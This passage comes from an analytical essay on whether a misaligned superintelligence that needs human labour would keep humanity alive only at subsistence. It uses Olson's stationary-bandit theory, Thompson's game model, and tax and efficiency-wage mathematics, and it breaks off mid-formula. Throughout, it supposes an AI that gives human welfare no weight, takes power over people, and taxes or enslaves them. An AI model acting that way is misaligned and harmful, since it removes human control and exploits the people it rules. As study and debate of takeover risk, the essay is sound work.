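# Preservation of humanity at subsistence level by an AI that needs human labour

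## State the claim: a ruler who needs his subjects will spare them

Preservation of humanity at subsistence level is one imagined outcome of building an artificial intelligence (AI) far more powerful than people. In this scenario, the AI does not care about human welfare but benefits from human work. It therefore keeps people alive and working, and takes most of what they produce beyond subsistence. Subsistence is the minimum consumption a population needs to survive and replace itself.

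Writers mostly raise this scenario as an objection to an argument for optimism. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a robber who settles down and taxes the same people every year protects them because he gains a stake in their output. Some writers infer that a powerful AI with a long time horizon would spare humanity for the same reason, even if its makers had failed to give it humane goals. Critics answer that such a stake protects only the productive capacity the ruler needs, so people might be kept like cattle on a ranch, with no more than it takes to keep them useful.

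The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in June 1863 that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed Cellarius, and thought people would probably be better off that way. He argued that we treat our horses, cattle and sheep kindly on the whole, and that machines would have the same reason to be kind to us, because they need people to build them, feed them, repair them and work their remains into new machines. Butler said this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and machinery was already helping to make machinery in 1863. He ended the letter, at least half in jest, by calling for "war to the death" against every machine.

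Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, collects several more sober, present-day versions of the claim. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI does every task better, since the total amount of AI is limited. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson holds that people who remain indispensable to production also keep their bargaining power. Brennan-Marquez draws a similar conclusion from evolutionary biology and game theory, arguing that a powerful AI with goals unlike ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Mohseni describes the hope that mutual need could substitute for alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. If it could, a failure of alignment would be survivable and perhaps even pleasant.

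### How a bandit comes to wear a crown

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) tried to explain why large societies have governments. Everyone gains from a peaceful order. In a band of fifty or a hundred people, each family's share of that gain is large enough for the band to keep the peace by agreement. In a society of a million, a person who helps keep the peace bears the whole cost of doing so and receives about a millionth of the benefit, so hardly anybody volunteers. Olson wrote that no one had ever found a large society that obtained order by agreement among its members, yet most large societies have had order for most of their history.

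Olson found the answer by chance while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Like other warlords, Feng taxed the people in his territory, but he also used his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated White Wolf, a roving bandit with a fairly substantial army. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. This seems odd, because both took people's property by force, and Feng did it all the time, whereas the roving bandits went away.

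Each kind of robbery affects next year's harvest differently. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. He gains nothing by leaving the villagers some grain, since the next gang will take it. The villagers know this too, so they stop producing or saving anything a gang could carry off, and competition among the thieves soon leaves little for any of them to steal.

Now suppose one gang leader is strong enough to hold a valley and keep the other gangs out. To use invented numbers, the villagers grow 100 sacks of grain a year if they expect to keep half, and 10 if they expect to lose everything. A gang that sweeps through takes all 10. A leader who stays and takes half every year gets 50, and the villagers keep the other 50. He leaves them half out of self-interest, because he collects more by taking a fixed share than by taking everything, as long as the villagers believe he will leave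 them the rest.

Several other restraints follow from the same calculation. Each subject now pays tax, so the ruler gains by forbidding murder and maiming. He suppresses rival thieves because he cannot tax what they steal. Once people can count on keeping what remains after tax, they save and invest, which increases later harvests and tax revenue. He may even pay for other public goods, which, like order, benefit everyone in the territory at once. Olson called this ruler a stationary bandit and his motive an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in a society's total output large enough that its holder loses when output falls. How far the ruler goes depends on the size of his stake. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar he spends raises that income by three dollars, since his share then only repays the dollar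 he spent.

Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand" and considered it a large one. From the first empires of Mesopotamia to about the French Revolution, the great majority of people lived under stationary bandits, and civilisation made considerable progress. That record is a starting point for anyone who wants to draw hope from the theory.

### The grasping hand

In the next section of the same paper, "The Grasping Hand", Olson discussed a remark by a monarchist in a poor village in southern Italy, who had said that a king looks after his country as the owner of a house looks after the wiring. Olson agreed that a king has an incentive to make repairs but found the comparison profoundly misleading, because the owner of one house among many has to compete for tenants. An autocrat in effect owns all the wealth in the country, including the people, so he can charge them a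 monopoly price for everything, even the use of their own labour.

So the self-interest that led the bandit to settle also leads him, in Olson's words, "to extract the maximum possible surplus from the whole society". Surplus is output beyond what is needed to keep the producers alive, able to work and replaced when they die. He raises his demands to the revenue-maximising rate, beyond which output would shrink so much that he would collect less. He also doesn't run out of uses for what he collects. Olson mentions the pyramids, Versailles and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes, but thought autocrats did most harm through their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains, which has no natural limit.

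Olson compared a stationary bandit to a rancher, who guards his cattle and sees that they have water, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. He meant to correct writers who called autocracies simply predatory, and the correction is fair. But a rancher also decides how many cattle to keep and when to slaughter them, and we can learn little from their water supply about how their lives go overall. Olson did not discuss that side of the comparison. Butler had also used farm animals as an example 130 years earlier, and had concluded that the human taste for meat had, on balance, made the lower animals much happier.

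Three other points in Olson's paper bear on how much comfort the theory can give.

Olson claimed only that the subjects of a stationary bandit are better off than they would be under anarchy. He thought secure democracies did better, partly because their leaders cannot take the whole surplus. People who already live in peace under a government they can vote out would be worse off under even the most rational autocrat.

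The argument requires a ruler who expects to stay in power long enough to collect future taxes. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and one who places no value on future output is a roving bandit again. An autocrat can promise never to confiscate, but by definition he has no judge above him to enforce the promise, so his subjects never wholly believe it and invest less than they otherwise would. Olson could find no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property.

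Finally, subjects cannot count on their anger to bring down a ruler who mistreats them. The logic that stops a million people from agreeing to keep the peace also stops them from overthrowing the man who taxes them, because each rebel runs the full risk for a tiny share of the benefit. Olson observed that resolute autocrats, from the first pharaohs to Saddam Hussein, have survived while inflicting terrible suffering.

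In the same paper, Olson wrote that hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough surplus above subsistence to pay for the guarding. The strong party's stake in keeping the weak one depends on that surplus and disappears when the surplus is too small.

### The same argument with an AI as ruler

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, has applied this theory to AI most explicitly. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he asks what a misaligned superintelligence, an AI with abilities far beyond those of the best humans, would do with people it could rob at will.

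The term "misaligned" covers a wide range of AI systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, applies it to systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society more broadly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, arranges the cases along a spectrum. Today's worst cases involve models that exploit loopholes, conceal information or take harmful actions in pursuit of an objective. At the far end would be a model with a durable objective fundamentally incompatible with human safety or control, though CSIS notes that current studies have not demonstrated such objectives in deployed frontier models. The dispute here concerns a hypothetical system near that far end. Thompson defines a misaligned superintelligence as one that assigns zero weight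 to human welfare.

Giving people zero weight is different from hating them. Thompson borrows a well-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them it needs zinc, which people own. The AI would not go out of its way to hurt or spare anyone. It gets the zinc in whatever way uses the fewest resources.

The paper considers progressively worse situations for humanity, including one in which people can flee to a rival AI and another in which they can withhold goods until the AI pays in advance. The case modelled on Olson has a single dominant AI. People cannot punish it or flee to a rival, and in the formal model they make no choices. In every period the AI either trades for zinc at the market price, steals everything it can, or taxes. Thompson describes taxation as a kind of theft that gives people nothing in return but leaves them enough that producing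 more zinc is still worthwhile.

| The AI's policy | AI's payoff in the first period | AI's payoff in each later period | Payoff to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | S | s | lowest |
| Tax | T | T | middle |
| Trade | E | E | highest |

Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E. Stealing brings the AI the most when it happens, but only the small amount s afterwards, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce, or because the theft has destroyed their capacity to. Trade can be ruled out immediately, since taxing brings the AI more in every period.

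What remains is a choice between one large haul followed by small ones and a steady middling income. It depends on the AI's discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received a period from now. A patient AI has a δ near 1. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now plus δs/(1 − δ) for everything after. The AI therefore taxes if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

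Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing. The denominator is how much its takings fall after a theft.

Let S be 100 and s be 20. If the tax brings in 60, the threshold is 40/80, or 0.5, so the AI taxes as long as it values next period's income at half or more of today's. If the tax brings in 85, the threshold falls to 15/80, or about 0.19, so even an AI that values next year's zinc at a fifth of this year's would still tax.

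The AI therefore needs less patience to settle for the harsher tax. A tax of 85 is already close to outright theft, so the AI gives up very little by stopping short. Patience also doesn't make the AI prefer the gentler tax. At a discount factor of 0.9, stealing is worth 280 over all time, a tax of 60 is worth 600 and a tax of 85 is worth 850, so a patient AI picks 85 if both taxes can go on indefinitely.

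That claim depends heavily on the condition "if both can go on indefinitely." Thompson holds T constant by assuming that the tax leaves people with enough incentive to keep producing. Above some tax level, this assumption fails and output falls. How people live under the AI depends on that level, which the model does not determine.

Thompson expects the patience condition to hold. A digital system can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. Designing AIs to care only about the near term, which some safety researchers have proposed to make them seek less power, might therefore backfire by turning a powerful AI into a looter. This seems right within the model, but Olson's ruler had to be secure as well as long-lived. An AI that expects a rival or a successor to take over its territory has a short horizon for that territory, even if the AI itself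 could run for much longer.

Ranking T above s also tacitly assumes that the AI does better with productive people than without them. Thompson defends this assumption by comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that makes zinc better than people do may have more valuable uses for its computing power. Others reject it outright. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are almost never the most efficient means to anything.

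### A ranking of human payoffs, with no levels

Even if we grant all of Thompson's assumptions, we can't tell from the model how badly people would fare under taxation. The model contains three human payoffs, one for each thing the AI might do, but specifies only their order, with trade best for people, then taxation, then theft. If trade is worth 10 to people and theft is worth −100, taxation could be worth −1, a mild nuisance, or −99, nearly as bad as theft. The AI would behave identically in both cases because it gives human welfare zero weight, so human payoffs don't appear in the condition that decides its behaviour.

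Thompson writes that an encompassing interest and a long horizon put an upper bound on how bad things will be for humanity. In the model, that bound is humanity's payoff from theft. Taxation is strictly better, but the model doesn't show by how much. The theft branch also already contains living people who go on producing a little for the AI to take, so the model is comparing two kinds of life under an AI that robs everyone. The paper's most modest claim, that catastrophe is not a foregone conclusion, still holds if catastrophe means total confiscation. But ranking taxation above theft is not enough to support the abstract's stronger claim that economics "offers an optimistic take on our superintelligent future".

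Thompson's own conclusion comes close to making the critics' case. There, Thompson considers what happens if the AI enslaves people and argues that enslavement "fits naturally" into the model. Thompson defines an enslaver as one who holds a property right to someone's output and does not pay the market price for it. The AI would then be a rational slave-owner instead of a rational autocrat, and would supply its human assets with food, healthcare and education if that maximised the value it could extract over the long run. Thompson finds this reassuring because self-interest still offers "a shield against gratuitous cruelty".

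The owner's self-interest protects workers only from "gratuitous" cruelty, the kind that reduces output. A rational owner still has reason to use cruelty that raises output or deters escape more cheaply than a guard does. He also has reason to provide healthcare only to workers who will recover and return to work. By Thompson's definition, this arrangement seems to be the same as that of the taxing AI in the main model, which also takes people's output without paying for it and leaves them whatever keeps them productive.

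### The counterargument

The strongest version of the claim keeps all of the economics, including the premises that the AI is patient and needs human work, and concerns what follows from them.

1. The AI gives human welfare no weight. People matter to it only through the output it can take from them.
2. People cannot punish the AI, escape it or hold out for better terms.
3. An AI in that position spends a unit of resources on people only if doing so brings back at least a unit that it can take.
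4. Beyond some level of consumption, more food, comfort, leisure or freedom no longer pays for itself in this way. That level is close to subsistence, and far below the standard of living people had before the AI existed.
5. People whose work is worth less than their keep, and people beyond the number the AI has a use for, bring back too little at any level of consumption.
6. A prediction gives ground for optimism only if the people in it live well. It is not enough that some of them live.

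Therefore, even an AI as patient and as dependent on human labour as the optimists suppose would give its workers only about what it takes to maintain the workforce, and such restraint is no reason for optimism.

The first two premises are Thompson's assumptions, and the third is Olson's rule for spending on public goods, applied to food and medicine. An optimist who accepts the model can hardly drop them. Bargaining theory also gives them some support. Mohseni points out that a bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would have if bargaining failed, and that for people this may be worse than what they had before the AI arrived. An AI with enough bargaining power gives people only enough "to keep them doing what they are doing". Mohseni also notes that very unequal partnerships in nature often last because the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction,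 as in domestication, and that people would be the domesticated partner in this case.

The hope is usually stated as a claim about "humanity", which makes it easy to overlook that it includes a claim about people who cannot work. An encompassing interest is a stake in total output. Olson's bandit forbids murder because the victims are taxpayers, and that reason protects a subject only while he can pay. An infant may count as a future worker. A person too old or too ill to work again consumes output without adding to it, so the ruler has no such reason to spare him unless the workers would produce less on seeing such people abandoned.

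That last qualification suggests the optimist's best reply, that the counterargument may be wrong about the level of consumption. Hungry people work badly. People who expect to keep nothing have no reason to work hard, which was Olson's starting point, and some kinds of work may need education, trust or a degree of freedom that a ruler cannot supply cheaply. Thompson adds that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, as some kings did, to persuade people to invest. If human work is valuable enough and hard enough to extract by force, the cheapest way to obtain it could be to let people live fairly well. The cost-minimising consumption, at which each unit of work costs the ruler least, can certainly lie above bare subsistence. The premise that it lies only a little above is an empirical claim that has so far not been supported.

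One can also reject the last premise's standard of optimism. A taxed or even enslaved humanity might count as good news compared with extinction, since its descendants could one day be free, though someone who thinks such lives are worse than no lives would disagree. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same standard as the critics. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* says it is doubtful that an AI that prizes symmetry would keep people alive at all, and that there is no real chance it would keep them "healthy and happy and free".

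The dispute therefore depends on several questions, most of them not about AI. How large a share does a patient ruler take, and does he take less as he grows more patient? How little can people consume before the lost work outweighs what the ruler saves? Can he get the work he wants by threats, without leaving people anything as a reward? Slave-owners, camp administrators, kings and militias have all faced versions of these problems, and how they treated the people they depended on is evidence that a ranking of payoffs cannot provide. Other questions concern what changes when the ruler is a machine, above all how long it would go on needing people, which was the condition Butler attached in 1863. Rival AIs or a human skill the AI cannot get elsewhere might win people better terms. If nothing does, the question remains whether a humanity kept alive on those terms is closer in value to an extinct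 one or to a free one.

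## Calculate how much a patient ruler takes

Thompson's model places the AI's tax between trade and theft but does not determine its size. McGuire and Olson (1996) had already worked out the size for human rulers in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. They turned Olson's story about bandits into a model of a ruler who chooses how heavily to tax and how much of the revenue to spend on public goods. The ruler is secure and patient, so he wants the largest yearly income he can sustain indefinitely.

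McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, restated the model in a compact form. Call the ruler's spending on public goods G, and let Y(G) be what the country would produce with those public goods if taxes discouraged nobody. A tax at rate t does discourage work and trade, so people actually produce only a fraction r(t) of that output. The ruler collects t·r(t)·Y(G) and keeps what remains after he has paid for the public goods:

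t·r(t)·Y(G) − G.

The ruler can choose the tax rate first and his spending on public goods second. However much he spends on public goods such as roads and police, he collects the most tax at the rate that makes t·r(t) largest, so he sets that rate. He then spends on public goods until the last unit of spending brings back one unit of tax. Since he collects only a fraction t of any extra income, that last unit has to raise the country's income by 1/t. This is the reciprocal rule behind Olson's example of a ruler who collects a third.

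In McGuire's numerical example, a tax of 10% shrinks output by 10%, a tax of 50% halves it, and Y(G) is 64 times the square root of G. An autocrat does best with a tax of 50%. He spends 64 on public goods, the country produces 256, he keeps 64 for himself and his subjects consume 128. A society that taxed itself only to pay for public goods would set the rate at 25%, spend 144, produce 576 and consume 432. So the autocrat's subjects consume less than a third of what they could have. He keeps only 64 of the 304 they lose, and most of the rest is output that is never produced.

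### Why a majority takes less

Olson thought a majority would treat the rest of the country better than an autocrat would, even if its members were just as greedy. An autocrat lives off taxes alone. Cutting taxes slightly from the rate he chose would make the country richer but leave his revenue unchanged, so he has no reason to do it. Members of a majority also earn wages and profits, so they would gain from the same cut because their own earnings would rise.

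In the model, a ruling group that earns a fraction F of all market income receives a total share of S = F + (1 − F)t, its earnings plus what it takes in tax from everyone else. McGuire's example gives these results for groups of different sizes:

| Ruler's share of market earnings | Tax rate | Spent on public goods | Transferred to the rulers | Private income after tax | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
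| None (autocrat) | 50% | 64 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| One fifth | 37.5% | 100 | 50 | 250 | 400 |
| One third or more | 25% | 144 | 0 | 432 | 576 |

The bottom row illustrates a result that McGuire and Olson proved in general. Rulers who earn a large enough share of market income stop taking anything for themselves and provide the ideal level of public goods. McGuire and Olson call such rulers a "super-encompassing" interest. In this example, rulers need to earn only a third of market income.

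By the same logic, Olson argued that a ruling interest stops taking more for itself when its last dollar of gain costs the country one dollar divided by the interest's total share of national income. An autocrat who takes half of all income stops when the cost reaches two dollars. A majority that receives four fifths of income, three fifths from earnings and one fifth from transfers, stops at $1.25. A lobby that represents 1% of the country's earning power has no reason to stop until the cost reaches a hundred dollars, so Olson warned against concluding that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships.

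Democracies don't seem to tax or spend less than autocracies. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado compared 162 countries and found that the more democratic ones had larger public sectors. For a country of average wealth, the public sector was estimated at about 37.5% of national income in a complete democracy and 24.5% in a complete autocracy. This counts against the prediction that democracies set lower tax rates. It matters less for estimating how much rulers keep, because much of a democracy's budget goes back to its voters in pensions and schools.

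The majority also shows restraint only if it pays the tax itself. McGuire considers a home population that governs itself perfectly fairly and also controls a colony, which it can tax at a separate rate. It taxes the colony at the rate a selfish autocrat would choose, and invests only as much there as he would. Fair treatment among the rulers therefore does not benefit their subjects unless both groups pay the same tax.

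### The revenue-maximising rate

The autocrat's rate of one half comes from the way people in McGuire's example respond to tax. Suppose instead that people supply e% more work when their after-tax wage rises by 1%. Economists call e the elasticity of labour supply. If the wage before tax stays the same, the ruler's revenue R is proportional to t(1 − t)^e, and the best rate for him follows in two lines:

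R = k·t·(1 − t)^e, where k is a constant.

dR/dt = 0 when 1 − t = e·t, so t = 1/(1 + e).

This rate maximises revenue, and workers keep the remaining share, e/(1 + e). The last three columns of the table below are rounded percentages of what people would produce without tax, and do not account for public goods.

| Elasticity e | Revenue-maximising rate | Output | Ruler collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
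| 2 | 33% | 44% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 58% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 72% | 7% |

In the formula, people's share depends only on how much work the ruler loses when he taxes them harder, not on how well they live. The people with the fewest alternatives therefore keep the least, although they probably need it most. A farmer with nowhere to go and children to feed works nearly as hard at a 90% tax as at 30%, so the ruler taxes him at 90%. A farmer keeps much more if he can move to the next valley or live comfortably on a smaller crop, because the ruler would lose much of his work by taxing him harder.

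McGuire and Olson wrote that a ruler's stake in his country's output "limits his tax-theft". A ruler can be limited in this way and still leave people badly off. Every ruler in the table takes less than everything, including the one who leaves people 7% of what they could have produced for themselves.

Greater patience hardly changes the rate a ruler sets. The rate that brings in the most revenue this year will usually bring in the most next year too, so a patient ruler usually has no reason to go lower. He might go a little lower if people respond more strongly over decades than over a single year, for instance by investing less or gradually moving away.

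### What growth does for the people who are taxed

The same formula gives a good argument against the subsistence claim. It sets only the share of their wages that people keep, so the amount they keep can grow without limit as wages rise. Suppose e is 0.5 and new machines make an hour of human work ten times as productive. The ruler's best rate is still two thirds. A worker keeps a third of ten times the old wage, which is more than three times the old wage before tax.

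This doesn't require kindness from the ruler, because if he cut everyone back to the old standard of living, they would work less and he would collect less. The counterargument in the previous section assumed that, beyond a point near subsistence, letting people consume more reduces what the ruler collects. Under this model's assumptions, that premise is false whenever work is productive enough.

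The result also holds for a wide range of elasticities. If productivity rises by a factor of k, people are better off than they were before the rise, when they paid no tax, whenever the elasticity e is greater than 1/(k − 1). For a tenfold rise, e only has to exceed one ninth. At an elasticity of 0.1 they would be slightly worse off, with a wage of about 91% of the old one.

The gain has to be in what human work produces. If machines produce ten times as much but an hour of human work produces no more than before, a worker who keeps a third of what he produces earns much less than he used to.

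The ruler also has to want the growth. *Failures in Governance* and the original model both assume that a richer country is good for whoever taxes it. *When is a State Predatory?* (1999) argues that development usually upsets the distribution of political power, which gives rulers a reason to oppose it. Contrary to what Olson's theory suggests, a larger stake in the economy and more concern for the future can make a ruler in that paper's model more likely to be predatory, because he has more to lose if he falls from power.

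Finally, the elasticity may change as people become richer or poorer. Usher (2014), in *How High Might the Revenue-maximizing Tax Rate Be?*, disputes the common belief that the revenue-maximizing rate must be well below 100%. Taxpayers reduce what the ruler can tax by working less and by evading, so a ruler who is good at catching evaders faces a weaker response. Some people work more when their income falls, because they still have to pay for food and rent. For them e is negative and the formula gives no peak, so the ruler gains from every tax increase until people can't work any harder or something else stops him.

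McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, found that a selfish autocrat can take so much that his subjects, because they are poor, work longer hours than they would under a perfectly benevolent government. The extra labour raises his return on roads and schools, so he builds more of them than the benevolent government would. An observer could therefore see hard work and good roads in a country whose people are poor.

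### Why the ruler leaves people anything

The growth argument works because people choose how much to produce, and the ruler can get more out of them only by letting them keep part of it. If he could force them to work, he might not need to leave them that share. But even a ruler who never forces anyone to work may leave them much less than the formula suggests, partly because, as Olson observed, subjects never wholly believe an autocrat's promise to limit what he takes.

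Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, modelled a primitive state whose rulers extort taxes for their own ends, and found that it can leave people poorer, and output lower, than either organised banditry or anarchy. The rulers may resemble a government that people have agreed to, because they may provide protection and other public goods. But they choose the goods that raise revenue, and people can end up worse off once the rulers have adjusted the tax. For example, a road into the hills helps farmers reach the market, but it also makes them easier to tax. Moselle and Polak found that even a weak state, still emerging from banditry, can do this damage, and that a corrupt one that makes side deals with bandits is especially bad. A 1997 version of the paper reached similarly pessimistic conclusions about a long-lived king whose taxes people can anticipate, so the problem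 isn't limited to short-sighted rulers.

*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) gives a simple example. A peasant divides one unit of effort between growing food and guarding it. If he spends x on guarding, he grows 1 − x, and bandits leave him a fraction x of the crop. He therefore keeps x(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when he splits his effort equally.

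Now a ruler takes over and hires enough guards to get rid of the bandits. He is better at taking food than they were, so a peasant who spends a fraction x of his effort on guarding keeps only x² of his crop. The peasant now does best by spending two thirds of his effort on guarding. He grows 1/3 of a unit and keeps 4/9 of it, which is 4/27, or about 0.15. That is some 40% less than he had under anarchy, even though the bandits are gone. Total output can also fall below its level under anarchy if more than a sixth of the population serves in the elite corps that helps the ruler collect.

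The ruler and the peasant would both gain if the ruler could commit to taking less, since the peasant would then stop wasting effort on guarding his crop. Konrad and Skaperdas attribute the bad outcome to a ruler who is very good at taking food and cannot make that commitment. If he is only as good at it as the bandits, the peasant gets the same 1/4 as before and the ruler keeps the whole gain from peace. In their model, peasants do better than under anarchy only if the ruler is worse at taking food than the bandits, and Konrad and Skaperdas could think of no circumstances in which he would be.

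People believe McGuire and Olson's ruler, but he is restricted to a single tax rate on everything they produce. In a 2015 paper, McGuire also considers a lump-sum tax, a fixed amount that people owe however much they produce. A farmer who grows three more sacks keeps only one of them under a tax of two thirds, but he keeps all three if he owes a fixed 60 sacks a year, so the fixed tax doesn't discourage him from growing more. The ruler can then raise the fixed tax until the farmer has the lowest standard of living he will put up with. In the model, the farmer works harder than he would under a benevolent government, and the ruler again provides more public goods, because they yield more when people work more. According to McGuire, Olson later used a similar system of taxation to help explain the Soviet economy's high investment and growth in the mid-twentieth century.

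McGuire calls lump-sum taxation unrealistic because the ruler would need perfect, free information. So the share that people keep under an ordinary tax depends partly on what the ruler doesn't know about them. Under a lump-sum tax, the only limit on what he takes is that he would lose power if their welfare fell below a certain level. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow could demand even more, until the work he lost to people's hunger and exhaustion outweighed the food he saved.

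## Find the least it costs to keep people working

Economists first studied the trade-off between food saved and work lost in poor farming countries. Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1957 that employers there would not cut wages below a certain point, however many people wanted work, because badly paid workers eat too little to work well. Economists use the term "efficiency wage" for the wage at which an employer pays least for each unit of work. James Mirrlees and Joseph Stiglitz built formal models on Leibenstein's idea in the 1970s. Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray later used it to explain why people without land can stay both hungry and unemployed. These people have no food of their own, so they need more from an employer before they can do a full day's work.

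The employer in this theory pays more than he has to, but only because it saves him money. A ruler who could set people's consumption directly would face the same problem, so we can use the theory to work out how much he would give them.

### The cheapest unit of work

Bliss and Stern (1978), in *Productivity, Wages and Nutrition, Part I*, set out the employer's problem in a form that carries over easily. Suppose a person who consumes c does λ(c) units of work (λ is the Greek letter lambda). If the ruler keeps N people, they do λ(c)N units of work between them and produce F(λ(c)N). He spends cN on their keep and is left with

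F(λ(c)N) − cN.

He can change two things, the number of people and what each of them consumes. One more person costs him c and adds F′·λ(c) to output, where F′ is the value of one more unit of work. One more unit of consumption for a person he already has costs him 1 and adds F′·λ′(c), where λ′(c) is the extra work that the extra unit brings. He stops when each change only just pays for itself:

F′·λ(c) = c and F′·λ′(c) = 1.

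Dividing the first equation by the second removes F′ and leaves

λ′(c)·c = λ(c).

The ruler raises each person's consumption until 1% more of it brings exactly 1% more work. If it brought 2% more work, he would do better to keep fewer people and feed each of them more, and if it brought only half a per cent more, to keep more people and feed each of them less.

A graph with consumption on the horizontal axis and work per person on the vertical axis shows the same result. The curve is flat at zero until consumption reaches bare survival, then climbs steeply and later levels off. The slope of a straight line from the origin to any point on the curve is the amount of work the ruler gets for each unit of consumption. The steepest line that still reaches the curve just touches it, and the point where it touches is the cost-minimising consumption.

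Suppose bare survival takes 1 unit and λ(c) = √(c − 1). Then λ′(c) = 1/(2√(c − 1)), so the condition becomes c = 2(c − 1), which gives c = 2.

| Consumption per person | Work per person | Consumption per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.3 |

Of the policies in the table, near-starvation takes the most food per unit of work, because people use almost everything they eat to stay alive. A ruler who wants the most work from the food therefore gives them twice what they need to survive. This is a fair point for optimists, though a small one.

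### Better-fed people or more people

F′ dropped out of the calculation, so the value of what people produce has no effect on how much each person gets. Suppose L units of work produce 40√L. The ruler keeps 100 people at a consumption of 2 each, they produce 400, and he has 200 left. If their output becomes ten times as valuable, L units of work produce 400√L. He then keeps 10,000 people, still at a consumption of 2 each, they produce 40,000, and he has 20,000 left.

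In the tax model of the previous section, a tenfold rise in productivity more than tripled what a worker kept. The population was fixed, so the ruler could get more work only by letting people keep more. Here he can add people instead, which requires giving up less.

Take that option away and the optimistic result returns. Fix N, and let each unit of work be worth A to the ruler. He now chooses c to make A√(c − 1) − c as large as possible, which gives

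A/(2√(c − 1)) = 1, so c = 1 + A²/4.

If A is 10, each person consumes 26, and if A is 100, each consumes 2,501. They get slightly more than half of what they produce, because feeding them more is the only way left to increase their output. The ruler's gain per person is A²/4 − 1, so if A is below 2, he loses on everyone he feeds and they aren't worth keeping.

These large numbers come from a curve that never levels off. A second curve, λ(c) = 1 − 1/c, also starts at bare survival, but it keeps work per person below 1 however much people consume. The cost-minimising consumption is still 2 when the ruler can vary the headcount, but with the headcount fixed the second curve gives c = √A.

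| Value of a unit of work, A | Consumption if λ = √(c − 1) | People's share of output | Consumption if λ = 1 − 1/c | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 52% | 3.2 | 46% |
| 100 | 2,501 | 50% | 10 | 11% |

If consumption above 3 didn't increase the work people did, the ruler would never give them more than 3, however much their work was worth. So how people would live under such a ruler depends on whether he can change their number and on the point at which more consumption stops making them more useful.

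### What bodies do with food

Nutrition research gives some idea of how physical work depends on food. *Productivity, Wages and Nutrition, Part II* (Bliss and Stern, 1978) starts from the standard recommendation of 3,000 calories a day for a man of 65 kilograms. Of these, 2,600 maintain his body while he does little more than wash and dress, and the other 400 allow moderate work. Above maintenance, the work he can do seems to rise in proportion to the extra calories over quite a wide range.

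Bliss and Stern point out that if calorie needs rise in a straight line with work, starting from 2,600, an employer saves food by giving each worker as many tasks as possible, because each extra worker needs 2,600 calories before doing any work. A man doing exceptionally heavy work, such as pulling a rickshaw, needs about 4,000 calories. That leaves 1,400 for work, three and a half times as many as a moderately active man has, for a third more food. Only muscle fatigue and digestion limit this saving. Counting food alone, an employer would therefore use the least for heavy labour by feeding people about one and a half times their maintenance needs and working them to the limit of their strength. The baseline is uncertain, since Bliss and Stern show that the lowest defensible estimates could bring the moderately active man's 3,000 calories down to about 2,050.

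Wartime records from the Ruhr coalfield, which Bliss and Stern reproduce, are consistent with this. Miners who had 1,200 calories a day beyond the 2,200 counted as maintenance produced 6.7 tons of coal each, and miners who had 2,000 produced 10.8. Including maintenance, a ton took about 510 calories of food on the smaller ration and about 390 on the larger one, so cutting the miners' food increased the amount of food needed per ton. German steelworkers' output fell from 122 to 78 tons a month between 1939 and 1944, as their calories for work fell from 1,900 to 1,150, though the war surely disrupted steelmaking in other ways.

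In an American experiment of the same decade, 32 volunteers lived on 1,600 calories a day for 24 weeks. According to the figures in Bliss and Stern, people who lost 10% of their body weight did 20% less work, and those who lost 20% did 80% less. Hungry people save energy by moving less, which gives a ruler a reason to keep his workers fed.

But a large ration is weak evidence that somebody lives well. Most of the miners' extra 800 calories went into digging coal. Cost-minimising consumption can be well above what a person needs to survive, and the job may still use up all of the difference.

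A garden wouldn't necessarily let workers consume more either. In part I, Bliss and Stern consider an employer who hires landless labourers alongside others who get a fixed amount of food from their own land. He pays the second group less by exactly the amount their land gives them, so everyone he hires consumes the same and he gets the benefit of the extra food. Those with land are more attractive to hire because he can pay them less.

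### The cost of a replacement

So far the workers have appeared from nowhere, fully grown. In reality somebody has to feed a child for years before it can do much work. Stiglitz (1986), in *The Wage-Productivity Hypothesis*, has a formula for a similar expense, an employer's cost of hiring and training. He treats a trained worker rather like a machine, whose yearly cost includes depreciation and interest on the purchase price. If raising a worker costs K, a fraction q of workers die or wear out each year, and the interest rate is i, then each worker costs the ruler

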